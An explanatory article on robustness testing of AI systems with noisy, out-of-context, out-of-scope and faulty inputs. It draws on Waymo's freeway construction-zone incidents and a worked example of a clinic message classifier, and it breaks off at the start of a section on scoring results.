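# Testing AI systems with noisy, out-of-context and unexpected inputs

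## What it means to test an AI system with unexpected inputs

Developers test AI systems with unexpected inputs to learn how the systems behave when their inputs or surroundings differ from the clean data used to build them. Such inputs arise in ordinary use and are not designed to do harm. Examples include a blurred photograph, a message full of typos, a question with no answer, and an error returned by a booking service. These tests examine what engineers call robustness, which is how well a system maintains its required behaviour when its inputs or surroundings change in a specified way.

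In a recent failure of this kind, three driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, on November 5, 2026 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing the closure and a separate incident in which a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no injuries or collisions resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The closure was the kind of roadworks every freeway driver eventually meets, and nobody had set it up to trick the cars.

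NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal car-safety regulator in July, lists thirteen earlier cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, when cars drove between the cones that marked off a lane. Waymo updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars in June, but the problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. At the end of November, Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

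Waymo tested its system before opening freeway rides to the public. Its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cited millions of freeway miles and "comprehensive testing". According to Government Technology, the preparation included staged hazards on a closed course, such as an overturned car, and simulations that engineers could rerun with one variable changed at a time. Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, had already said, in remarks quoted in CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway* (2025), that critical events are rarer on freeways than on city streets, so engineers get fewer chances to see how the system handles them.

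### Why a high test score does not settle the question

Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned in Sataua's article that the software keeps changing, so many of those miles may have been driven with somewhat different software. But even if the figure is exactly right, it is compatible with the failures at closures, because an average mostly reflects common conditions. If one input in 10,000 shows a closed lane, a system that gets every one of those wrong and everything else right still scores 99.99%.

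A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, the examples to which its developer fits it. In the standard test, the developer sets some examples aside at random before training and scores the finished model on them. A high score on this held-out data shows that the model has done more than memorise. A further limitation of this test, however, is that the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, such as the same cameras, cities and months of the year.

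D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the held-out test as a kind of contract. Write P for the source of the training data, understood as a probability distribution over inputs X and their correct outputs Y. The risk of a model f is its average error on data from P:

$R_P(f) = E_{(X,Y) \sim P}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$

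Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong output. A held-out test estimates this number, so it supports claims about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P, but not on data from anywhere else.

In use, the inputs come from some other distribution, Q. The difference between the data in training and the data in use is distribution shift, and the risk that a user actually bears is

$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + [R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]$

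The held-out test measures only the first term on the right. Collecting ten times as much held-out data from P makes the estimate of that term more precise but provides no further information about the bracketed term. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls risk under shift a deployment quantity.

Shift comes in several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule that links input to answer stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned to recognize dogs from photographs and is then shown drawings of dogs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines label shift as a change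 in how often each answer occurs. For example, a disease might become more common while each case looks the same as before. In concept shift, the rule itself changes, so the answer that used to be correct for an input is now wrong.

Researchers disagree about how to classify inputs that belong to no category the model knows. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) classifies them as concept shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* classifies them as a shift in the inputs. For a tester, the label matters less than the fact that every answer the model can choose is wrong.

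Testing with unexpected inputs remains relevant even for models trained on much of the public web. Such broad training leaves less of the world outside the training data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* grants that it often helps with new material, but the data in use still never quite match the training mixture. There is some evidence that this gap persists in practice. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a measure that includes robustness, consistency and the ability to predict one's own failures.

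D'Amour and colleagues found that models can behave differently on unexpected inputs for reasons unrelated to how far Q lies from P. They trained production-grade models repeatedly, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values. The models scored about equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. If a mismatch between training and use were the whole explanation, identically trained models should fail in the same way. Instead, the training data did not determine which of many equally good solutions a model would reach. A stress-test result therefore applies to the particular trained model tested. A developer who retrains with a new seed may see the same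 held-out score but quite different behaviour on blurred images.

The shifts worth testing depend on the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system should work. The driverless-car industry calls this the operational design domain. Waymo described an amended domain in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The amendment, which the DMV approved in November 2025, added a new type of vehicle and territory including San Diego and Sacramento. The training data may not match the operating domain. For example, lane closures are ordinary events for a freeway taxi but may be scarce in the data. Adding a city or a sensor can shift the inputs again.

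### How this differs from adversarial testing

Much of the research on robustness concerns attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a system fail, usually by searching for a change that works. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, distinguish robustness against such manipulation from natural robustness, which concerns changes that occur on their own where the system is used. Testers call a defined change of either kind a perturbation.

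The two kinds of testing compute different quantities. A tester of natural robustness samples or constructs changes that ordinary use could produce and reports how the model does on average. An adversarial tester fixes a set S of permitted changes, often those too faint for a person to notice, and searches S for the worst one. With T for a change to input x, whose correct answer is y:

Natural: the average of $\ell(f(T(x)), y)$ over plausible changes T

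Adversarial: the maximum of $\ell(f(T(x)), y)$ over all T in S

A model can perform well on average across changed inputs and still fail badly on a few of them. If one change in a million breaks the model, a tester who samples a thousand changes at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding a failure. An attacker who can calculate which small changes raise the error fastest may find one almost immediately.

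Success against attacks does not carry over to ordinary use either, for a different reason. A model that withstands every change in S may still fail on changes outside S, and fog or a row of traffic cones alters an image far more than a faint pattern of pixels does. A search that finds no failure may also just have been weak. Even so, training against attacks might well help with certain kinds of noise, but a developer would have to measure that.

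Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical image classifiers that show how much such tests can differ. Researchers tested a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Researchers trained a second model, which detects signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on a collection from the United States. Both studies used the same measure to report accuracy before and after the change. Yet the attack results would be of almost no use to an American hospital wondering whether the X-ray approach suits its patients, and the cross-country result would be of little use to a laboratory worried about tampering.

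### Four families of input

Every test case needs an expected response, the behaviour testers count as correct. It can be the same answer as before, a different answer, or no answer. Unexpected inputs fall into four families, and the usual expected response differs between them.

| Family | What it covers | Everyday example | Usual expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy inputs | Familiar content in a degraded or untidy form | A voice command over the sound of a vacuum cleaner | The same answer |
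| Out-of-context inputs | Valid content in an unusual setting, or mixed with material irrelevant to the task | A sum about ticket prices with a stray remark about the weather | The same answer |
| Out-of-scope inputs | Inputs the system was not built for, or that have no correct answer | A question about a skin rash to a furniture shop's chatbot | No answer |
| Faults in tools or surroundings | A tool, a data source or the physical scene fails or changes | A travel assistant's booking service times out | The same result by another route, a changed action, or a report of failure |

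A system should give the same answer to a noisy input as to a clean one only if the noisy input still contains the information needed to answer. If a tester blurs a photograph of a parking sign slightly, the system should still read the hours correctly. If the blur is so heavy that no person could read the sign, the system should abstain, which means declining to answer, asking for a clearer picture, or passing the case to a person. Blur, compression and background sound are corruptions, which are perturbations that degrade the signal. Rewording is also a perturbation, but it leaves the signal intact. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", which should trigger the same action.

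The difficulty with out-of-context inputs is deciding what is irrelevant. The remark about the weather has no bearing on the price of two tickets, but it might matter to someone who asks whether to go. Models also make the mistake of relying on context they should ignore. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the spots they judged cancerous, so ink was associated with cancer in the training images. In a clinic where the classifier helps doctors make that judgment, they would not have drawn the marks yet.

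Out-of-scope tests turn the ordinary idea of success around, since a fluent and confident reply about the rash is exactly the failure.

Faults in tools or surroundings are the most mixed of the four. Rabanser and colleagues, who study "natural variation and incidental faults" rather than attacks, distinguish breakdowns from harmless changes. If a database returns the same columns in a new order, or writes its dates differently, an agent should finish its task as before. If a tool times out or returns garbage, the agent should retry or find a fallback, and if nothing works, it should report that it could not do the task. Testers create such breakdowns deliberately, a technique called fault injection.

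The Waymo closures also belong in this last family, because the surroundings had changed. They show why "stable under change" is a poor definition of robustness. A car that carries on at speed when cones appear is stable, but the cars needed to slow down, leave the lane or stop. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness means little until the developer specifies what is robust and what it is robust to. The claim also needs a baseline, the score on clean inputs with which testers compare the perturbed scores.

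### Who judges the evidence

An assessor is anyone who judges a system from the developer's evidence. Waymo has several. Before its cars return to California's freeways, the company must give the DMV sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The federal regulator receives Waymo's recall reports, and Government Technology mentions an independent audit that Waymo published around the time of the freeway launch. For other systems, the assessor may be a buyer, such as a hospital, or a certification body, which in the European Union can take part in the checks the law requires before a high-risk system goes on sale.

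Few of these people watch a test, mostly for practical reasons. The developer owns the system, the test track and the simulator. It runs many tests long before an assessor takes an interest, often on software versions it has since replaced. Repeating a test would require the developer's staff and equipment, and perhaps data that the developer may not share. The assessor usually receives a document instead.

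Waymo's July filing with NHTSA leaves out much about the cause of the recall and the testing of the new software. The company's own safety committee reviewed the incidents, and its own safety board decided on the recall. Waymo left the box for the cause empty. In the box for the defect, it gave two explanations joined by "and/or": the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a fault of perception and the second a fault of priorities, so they call for different tests, but the filing does not show how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each fault. Waymo also lists the new software's improvements and confirms that every affected car had it by June 29. The form has no box for test results and Waymo included none, so the regulator could not learn from the filing which kinds of closure Waymo had tried the new software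 on, or how often the cars had still driven in.

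## Choosing the inputs and writing the test cases

Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues calculated in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) that a small greyscale photograph, 640 pixels by 480, can take about $10^{739811}$ different forms. Developers can test only a tiny fraction of these, and the same is true of text and speech. Most of the work in designing a test suite is therefore deciding which behaviour has to hold, which changes to make to the inputs, what a correct response to each change would be, and how many cases to write for each.

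Suppose a clinic receives a few hundred written messages a day from patients. A classifier sorts them into urgent (a nurse phones back within minutes), same-day and routine. It can also abstain and pass the message to a receptionist. The clinic wants to know how well the classifier handles messages as patients actually write them.

### What must hold, and against what

A robustness claim has two parts, which Tamponi and colleagues call robustness *of what* (the aspect of performance that must stay stable) and robustness *to what* (the changes the system must withstand).

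The aspect of performance to test depends on which errors matter most. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a filter that picks safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through should be harmless, even if it also holds back some harmless videos. The shoplifting detector may need high recall, the share of actual thieves it catches, and a shop may put up with false alarms to get it. The clinic is in a similar position to the shop, because a routine message wrongly marked urgent takes up two minutes of a nurse's time, while a message about chest pain wrongly marked routine could lead to a death. The clinic should therefore protect recall on urgent messages. These are a small share of the total, so overall accuracy could stay high even if recall on them fell sharply.

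The list of changes has to be just as specific. "Robust to messy text" would be a useless requirement, because nobody could tell whether the system had met it. Tamponi and colleagues name three things that narrow the list: the use case, the data and the model. The clinic's use case is messages from ill and worried people, many of them writing on phones, so typos and half-finished sentences are likely. The data are text, which people can garble at the level of the character, the word or the sentence. Blur and glare matter only if patients can attach photographs. The model matters because different designs fail on different inputs. A system that searches for keywords misses "chset pain". A large language model reads text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and Tran (2026), in *perturber*, notes that even a doubled space changes the tokens the model receives.

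Developers should probably give the least weight to the model when choosing inputs. Patients will make the same typos whichever model the clinic uses, and a test suite designed around one model's weaknesses may become outdated when the clinic replaces that model.

The developer also has to decide how far performance may fall below the baseline before the system fails the test. Tamponi and colleagues tie this tolerance to the stakes, allowing less decline for clinical decisions. A non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), describes a six-step method that starts with setting requirements and metrics. The developer then plans the experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is acceptable, repeating the process if it falls short. The order matters because a developer who sets the tolerance after seeing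 the results can always choose one that the system meets.

### Listing the deviations

Incident reports, logs and user studies supply the changes that have already happened. The clinic's receptionists may remember a message in Spanish that sat unread over a weekend. Its logs hold thousands of real typos. A researcher who watches patients dictate messages into their phones will see how the software garbles drug names. These sources reveal little about events that have not happened yet, and logs contain only the messages people managed to send.

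Engineers use hazard analysis to imagine, in a structured way, failures that have not yet happened. One method is the Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), which the chemical company ICI developed in the early 1970s for its plants. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives a simple example. A team from several disciplines takes an item (a valve), one of its parameters (flow) and a guide word ("too much"), and works out what would happen if the valve let too much through.

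Zendel and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They modelled vision as a flow of information from light sources, through a medium such as air and via objects, to a camera and then an algorithm, and they looked for anything along the way that loses information. They divided this chain into seven locations with a total of 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium. Crossing these with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three of the researchers covered each location, and the exercise took a year. It produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. One combination, an object's texture with the guide word "no", gives a blank surface. This is a problem for stereo vision, which judges distance by matching points between two images, because a blank surface has no points to match.

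The same guide words work on the clinic's messages:

| Guide word | Example in computer vision | Example in a clinic message |
|---|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light | The message is empty |
| More | A lamp shines more strongly than expected | The message runs to 2,000 words |
| Less | The exposure is too short | The whole message is "help" |
| As well as | Two lights shine on one object | A signature or a relative's medical history follows the request |
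| Part of | One object hides part of another | The message breaks off in mid-sentence |
| Reverse | A light source casts a shadow | Dictation drops the "no" from "no chest pain" |
| Other than | A lamp casts an unexpected pattern of light | The message is in Spanish, or concerns a bill |
| Late | The camera's flash fires after the exposure | The web form delivers Friday night's message on Monday |

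Testers would probably not get the idea for the late message from logs, because its text looks normal and the only error is the phrase "since this morning".

Developers can also use such a checklist to find gaps in an existing test set. Six experts picked out the 289 entries in CV-HAZOP that apply to stereo vision and searched for them in three widely used datasets. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained 76 of the 289. Two sets of indoor scenes from the Middlebury benchmark contained 34 and 57. All three datasets lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several interacting lights.

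There is also some evidence that images containing the checklist's hazards are harder for algorithms. On the indoor sets, the error rates of six stereo algorithms were 1.15 to 1.97 times as high in areas that showed a hazard as in the images overall. The KITTI results were less consistent, partly because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances had also failed on reflections and very dark materials. Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, later tested nine algorithms on five datasets and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. The checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

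The analysis depends heavily on the people who do it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations, and notes that there is no systematic procedure for adapting the guide words to a new field. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which adapts a related set of guide words to a medical robot, also says that success depends on how creatively the analysts think. A combination of parameter and guide word with no entry may be harmless, or the team may have missed the harm.

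The car industry standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken, including hazards nobody has thought of yet. They come from a gap in the specification or a limit on performance that shows up in particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. The draft version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2021), gives the example of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. It does not cover deliberate attacks.

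ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas according to whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) summarises the goal as making area 3 as small as possible. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes the steps as defining the operating domain, identifying triggering conditions, building scenarios around them and deriving concrete tests. A scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 when somebody discovers it, and from area 2 to area 1 when the developers have reduced the risk to an acceptable level and can show it. Freeway construction closures were in area 2 for Waymo by June 2026, when it updated its software. The update should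 have moved them into area 1, but the incidents that autumn showed that it had not.

The number of scenarios is a poor measure of progress here. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not their risk, so one undiscovered scenario may pose more risk than a hundred known ones. Developers can evaluate known scenarios one by one. For unknown scenarios, the standard requires statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low, and long test drives are one way to gather it.

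*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that safety within defined conditions is not enough for a self-driving vehicle. An unforeseen event can push the vehicle out of its operating domain at short notice, and its response must still be acceptably safe. For a test designer, this means writing some cases from just outside the operating domain, such as the Spanish message if the clinic's system handles only English.

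In medicine, practice lags well behind this kind of planning. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models, large models that can serve many medical tasks. About 31% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence, in 33% of cases, was consistent performance across several datasets. Xian and colleagues consider this a weak guarantee because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. For example, if two hospitals use the same scanner, consistent performance at both is weak evidence of how a model will perform at a third hospital with a different one. Only 9.8% of the models had been evaluated on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data.

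Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations that most need testing. Much existing research instead allows any change to the input within some mathematical distance, such as any edit of up to five characters in a patient's record. This makes guarantees easier to prove, but nobody would make most of those edits. Xian and colleagues sketch a specification for a chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicines. It includes typos and rewording, partly missing patient information, drugs that do not exist, and requests for prescription drugs, which the chatbot should refuse. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly tailors a benchmark to medical images, with 28 of its 40 types of perturbation specific to medicine.

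Tailoring clearly makes tests more efficient and more relevant. But Xian and colleagues also argue that, for efficiency, it is enough to test under commonly anticipated conditions, which seems too strong. A specification contains only what its writers anticipated, so it doesn't cover area 3. Their two sample specifications also list topics without giving a number of cases or a pass mark, so a developer would still have to turn "drug combinations" into a countable set of tests.

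### Fixing the expected response

*A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (2021) builds two suites of test cases from one set of images. One contains slightly modified images, which the system should respond to much as it does to the originals. The other contains severe modifications, such as the effects of a distorted lens or a broken light, which the system should handle as faults. The developer has to decide how severe a modification must be before the system should treat it as a fault.

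Often nobody knows the right output, or finding it would take too much work. Software testers call this the oracle problem. The clinic's nurses might label 500 messages by hand, but not 50,000.

One way around the problem is metamorphic testing, which the computer scientist T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998. Suppose a program computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still use the rule that $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$. The tester runs the program on 1.234 and on $\pi - 1.234$ and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A metamorphic relation is a rule like this one, which states how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way.

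For the clinic, let $f(x)$ be the urgency that the classifier assigns to message $x$, with routine as 0, same-day as 1 and urgent as 2. Two relations are useful:

Adding an email signature: $f(T(x)) = f(x)$

Adding a serious symptom: $f(T(x)) \geq f(x)$

The clinic can apply both relations to thousands of unlabelled messages. But metamorphic relations detect inconsistency and can miss consistent errors, so a classifier that marked every message as routine would satisfy both.

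Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method for testing language models that covers this hole. Their method, CheckList, has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple inputs with known answers. "I can't breathe" must come out as urgent.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer. Replacing one city's name with another should not alter whether a model reads a review as positive.
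- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. Adding an insult to a complaint about an airline should not make the complaint look more positive.

The invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations. The minimum functionality tests compare the model's outputs with answers that a person has checked, so the classifier that marks everything as routine would fail them. The tester makes a grid of these test types and a list of capabilities, such as handling negation or understanding the order of events, and fills it in with tests. In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. CheckList has no separate test type for abstention, but a developer can test it with a minimum functionality test whose correct answer is "pass to a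 person".

The clinic's first table of cases might look like this:

| Input | Source | Expected response | Severity of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos: "chset pain since this mornign" | Message logs | Urgent, as for the clean version | High: emergency care comes late |
| Dictation errors: "chess pain and I can't breed" | User study with patients who dictate | Urgent if a nurse can recover the meaning, otherwise pass to a person | High: emergency care comes late |
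| Pasted email signature: a repeat prescription request from an "Emergency Planning Officer" | Message logs | Routine, as without the signature | Low for one message, higher if false alarms crowd the urgent queue |
| Irrelevant family history: "Dad had a stroke in 1998. Can I move Thursday's blood test?" | Hazard analysis ("as well as") | Routine, as without the first sentence | Low, as for the signature |
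| Another language: "Me duele mucho el pecho" (my chest hurts a lot) | Incident report from reception | Pass to a person at once, marked as a language the system does not handle | High: an emergency may sit unread |
| Empty message | Hazard analysis ("no") | No urgency label; ask the patient to write again and alert reception | Medium: the form may have lost a real request |
| Billing query: "Why did you charge me twice?" | Message logs | No urgency label; send to the billing office | Low: the patient waits longer for an answer |
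| Cut-off message: "Took the new tablets and now my throat is" | Incident report from a nurse | Pass to a person at once | High: the missing words may describe an allergic reaction |

The family history case needs the most care. "My father had a heart attack at 50" is irrelevant when a patient asks to move a blood test, but it matters when the patient also reports chest pain. The clinic therefore has to set the expected response for the whole message rather than assume that family history never changes the answer.

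A careless rule for altering inputs can spoil many test cases at once. AESIA's guide gives the example of a classifier that detects false reports. The tester selects equal numbers of reports labelled true and false, replaces a random 5% of the words in each with words from a general Spanish word list, and studies how sensitive the classifier is to the changes. If one of the five words replaced in a 100-word report is "not" or "knife", the altered report may describe a different event, and the classifier might be right to change its answer.

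### Producing the cases

The quickest way to produce many cases is to transform inputs that already have labels. Tran's perturber is a free software library with 68 text edits in 11 families. Its word-level edits include keyboard slips, missing apostrophes, British spellings and synonyms. Other families change the layout, add stray quotation marks around the text, or put an emotional plea in front of it. A tester applies one edit at a time and, if the edit doesn't rely on a language model, can reproduce the altered text exactly from a recorded seed. Tran argues for a shared catalogue because two studies that test "typos" may use quite different edits, so their scores are not comparable.

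Transformation gives the clinic the original of every altered message for comparison, so any change in the answer must come from the edit or, if the model's output varies from run to run, from chance. But the library contains only the edits that somebody thought to program, and its simulated typos may differ from those of a person in pain. Respelling also can't turn a request for a prescription into a question about a bill.

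Collecting real messages fixes much of this, since they contain the typos patients actually make, in realistic proportions. But rare events are hard to collect, and a year of messages may include only a handful that break off midway through an emergency. Someone must also label each message and remove the patient's details. And because collected messages don't come with typo-free versions for comparison, the clinic cannot easily tell whether a wrong answer came from the typos or from a hard medical question.

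Simulation is most useful where real trials would be dangerous or slow. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that generates layouts of obstacles as structured text and runs navigation software through them in Unity, a 3D engine. If the software breaches its safety limits, the system flags the layout as an area 3 scenario so that engineers can study and fix the failure. The layouts use a coarse grid of symbolic positions rather than a detailed rendering of the scene, so they can expose trouble with clutter or a narrow passage, but probably not with glare from a wet floor. Every simulator has some form of this limitation, because a system cannot fail in simulation on something that the simulator's designers left out. The clinic could have a language model play the patients, but its messages might leave out some of the ways real patients write.

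Fuzzing takes less imagination than the other methods. The tester feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin reported that random characters crashed between a quarter and a third of the Unix utilities they tried. At the clinic, fuzzing might show that a message made entirely of emoji, or one with 40,000 characters, crashes the web form. Fuzzing is much worse at finding wrong answers, because a classifier returns a label for almost any input and a wrong label doesn't cause a crash. To catch wrong labels, the tester has to combine fuzzing with metamorphic relations.

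Fuzzing also raises the question of when to stop. Testers of ordinary software often measure coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run. Pei and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed an equivalent for neural networks, which consist of many simple units called neurons. For a chosen threshold $t$:

$\text{neuron coverage} = \dfrac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ on at least one test input}}{\text{all neurons}}$

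Neuron coverage is easy to compute, but it does not seem to track what testers care about. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test suites with higher and lower coverage and compared them. The suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, and their inputs looked less natural. Coverage is probably less informative for networks than for code because a line of code does one definite job, while a network's behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, so activating each neuron once shows little. The share of relevant hazards that a test set contains, as in CV-HAZOP, is harder to work out but at least relates to the conditions in which the system will operate.

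### Checking that each case is valid and realistic

Altering an input can make a bad test case if the edit changes the correct answer, so that the expected response is no longer right, or if it produces something that would never occur in use.

Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare 313 pairs of original and altered text to check whether perturber's edits changed the meaning. Formatting edits, such as extra spaces, preserved the meaning every time. Word-level edits, which include typos, preserved it in only 74% of pairs. If the model's ratings were right, an invariance test would have the wrong expected response in about a quarter of those cases. These figures are rough because they come from only six original texts.

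The ratings also need checking. In one of Tran's printed examples, the model passed a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" as having the same meaning, though the rewrite begins "Why did the capital of France". The example is cut short, but this looks like a different question. The checks were still worth running, since they exposed two genuine defects in Tran's own software.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tested the robustness of language models on medical tasks. Only 11 used scenarios that a clinician could plausibly meet in routine work. Of the 19 studies that Chang and colleagues judged implausible, 15 relied on intent to deceive, for example by asking the model to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three did not match any real clinical process, for instance because they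 replaced key medical terms with an artificial placeholder, whereas real notes record missing information as "unknown" or "not documented". The remaining study swapped the patient's gender.

Chang and colleagues accept false information in a test when the error is realistic, such as when a patient misremembers a dose or a colleague makes a mistake at handover. Some of their borderline judgments are debatable. For example, they classed a study of whether small talk affects ChatGPT's medical advice as intentional misrepresentation, although patients do make small talk. They acknowledge that the classification is partly subjective.

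Experts took part in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those 19 used plausible scenarios. Many of the experts had helped only with the design or only with judging the answers. Chang and colleagues want experts involved throughout, from defining the problem to interpreting the results.

At the clinic, two nurses could label each altered message without seeing the original or each other's answer. If both give the original label, the test case stays as it is. If both give the same new label, the edit changed the meaning, and the clinic should correct the expected response. If they disagree, it is often better to keep the message and make abstention the expected response, because a person should read any message that two nurses label differently. Discarding these messages would also gradually remove the difficult ones from the suite.

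Human review is slow, so a developer with thousands of cases may want to automate part of it. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses active learning, in which people judge selected images and a model trained on their judgments assesses the rest. The paper compares this method with two others on one public and one industrial dataset. According to the paper, firmer conclusions would need more datasets.

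### Choosing strengths and combinations by risk

Most perturbations come in different strengths, such as one typo in a message or ten. Benchmarks often call this severity, which is easy to confuse with the severity of a failure. The clinic should choose strengths that match those in its logs, plus at least one strong enough that the system should abstain. If it tests only one mild strength, it will not learn where performance starts to fall.

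The riskier a change is, the more test cases it should have, where risk combines how likely a failure is with how much harm it would do. Cut-off messages are rare, but they should get more cases than billing queries, which may arrive every hour. A mistake with a billing query does little harm, while the missing half of a cut-off message may describe an emergency.

Estimates of how often a dangerous combination occurs should account for any dependence between its conditions. ISO 21448 requires this when developers use the frequency of a scenario to argue that a risk is low. Suppose 5% of the clinic's messages are urgent and 10% contain many typos. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of messages would meet both conditions. But people who are frightened or short of breath probably type badly. If 40% of urgent messages contain many typos, 2% of all messages meet both conditions, four times as many.

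The number of test cases also grows quickly as inputs are combined. Suppose the clinic wants to vary four things: the state of the text, what the patient has added, the length and the channel. With three options for each, there are $3^4 = 81$ combinations. Applying every combination to 200 base messages gives 16,200 cases. At 20 seconds per case, each nurse would spend 90 hours reviewing them.

Pairwise selection cuts this down by requiring only that every pair of options appear together in at least one case. Nine combinations are enough:

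| Case | Text | Addition | Length | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | None | Short | Web form |
| 2 | Clean | Signature | Medium | Phone app |
| 3 | Clean | Family history | Long | Email |
| 4 | Typos | None | Medium | Email |
| 5 | Typos | Signature | Long | Web form |
| 6 | Typos | Family history | Short | Phone app |
| 7 | Dictation errors | None | Long | Phone app |
| 8 | Dictation errors | Signature | Short | Email |
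| 9 | Dictation errors | Family history | Medium | Web form |

Any two options from different columns, such as typos and email, appear together in exactly one row. The clinic now has 1,800 cases, and each nurse needs ten hours. The reduction grows with the number of factors. Thirteen factors with three options each have almost 1.6 million combinations, but 15 cases can cover every pair of options from different factors.

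The justification for stopping at pairs comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) studied failures in several kinds of program, including medical devices and a web browser, and found that most depended on one or two conditions and none on more than six. It is less clear that this holds for neural networks, whose errors need not come from mishandling particular conditions. The order of edits can also matter. Tran gives the example of capitalising each word of "hello world" and then deleting the space, which produces "HelloWorld"; the reverse order produces "Helloworld".

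Pairwise selection also skips most larger combinations by design. The four factors allow 108 combinations of three options, and the nine rows contain 36 of them. For example, no row has a short email full of typos. The clinic should add by hand any missing combinations that its hazard analysis marks as dangerous, such as an urgent, badly dictated message that breaks off before the end.

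## Scoring the results

Once the clinic has its test cases, it has to turn the classifier's responses into numbers. Suppose it takes 1,000 real messages that nurses have labelled, runs the classifier on them, adds typos and runs it again. (All the clinic's figures are invented.) The classifier gives the expected response to 920 messages when they are clean and to 880 when they contain typos. Because both runs use the same messages, the clinic can also see what happened to each one:

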